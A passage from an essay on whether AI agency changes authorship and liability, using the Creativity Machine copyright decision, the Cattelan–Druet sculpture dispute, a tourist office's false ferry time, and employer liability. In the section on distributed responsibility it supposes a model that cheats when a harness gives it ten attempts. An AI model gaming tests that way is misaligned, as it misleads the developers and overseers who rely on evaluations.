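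The decision does not address whether the Creativity Machine acted in some other sense. It also doesn't prevent people from holding copyright in works they make with AI, so the café owner who spent a week rewriting her prompt and repainting the boats might hold copyright in at least part of her picture.

Losing a claim to authorship is poor evidence that someone lacked agency, as the case of Maurizio Cattelan's wax sculptor, Daniel Druet, shows. Druet clearly acted intentionally when he modelled Cattelan's kneeling Hitler and pope struck down by a meteorite. He still failed to win recognition as the works' author, and in 2022 a Paris court noted that Cattelan alone had given the instructions for staging the figures.

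The ruling is narrower than Arielli implies. The court found Druet's claim inadmissible because he had sued Cattelan's gallery and a museum, but not Cattelan. The ruling is better evidence of how the art world and the courts assign credit than of who contributed most to the figures.

Authorship and liability can also belong to different people. If one of the figures had collapsed on a visitor because Druet had built it badly, Cattelan's authorship would hardly have protected Druet from a claim for damages.

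### Whether anything has to change

Even if the tourist office, the developer, the model and the many people whose writing it was trained on produced the false ferry time together, the family's claim still depends on who invited them to rely on the page and who could have checked it. The office invited them to rely on it and could have checked it in a minute. The answer is the same whether or not the model is an agent.

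Even if a model were fully an agent, that wouldn't excuse the company that uses it. A bus driver is an agent with beliefs, intentions and a conscience, but if he injures someone by running a red light at work, his employer will generally have to pay compensation. A company likewise can't escape liability just by showing that its model acted, and the model has no money to pay compensation itself.

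Distributed agency can still change what people ought to do beforehand. If a model cheats only when a certain harness gives it ten attempts, the cheating depends on both, so each developer has a degree of responsibility of 1. Both could still have a low degree of blame, because each may have tested its own part properly and never seen the other's. The sensible remedy is to require someone, such as the company that sells the combination, to test it. If that company then skipped the test, it would be to blame, whereas before it might not have been.

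Some harm would remain that no reasonable test could have revealed. Lawmakers can make the developer or seller pay for it without proof of fault, as they do for some defective products, or they can spread the cost through insurance. Either way, people may have to accept that nobody deserves blame. This isn't because the action had many contributors, since a programmer who built, trained and ran a model alone could also be blameless for such harm.
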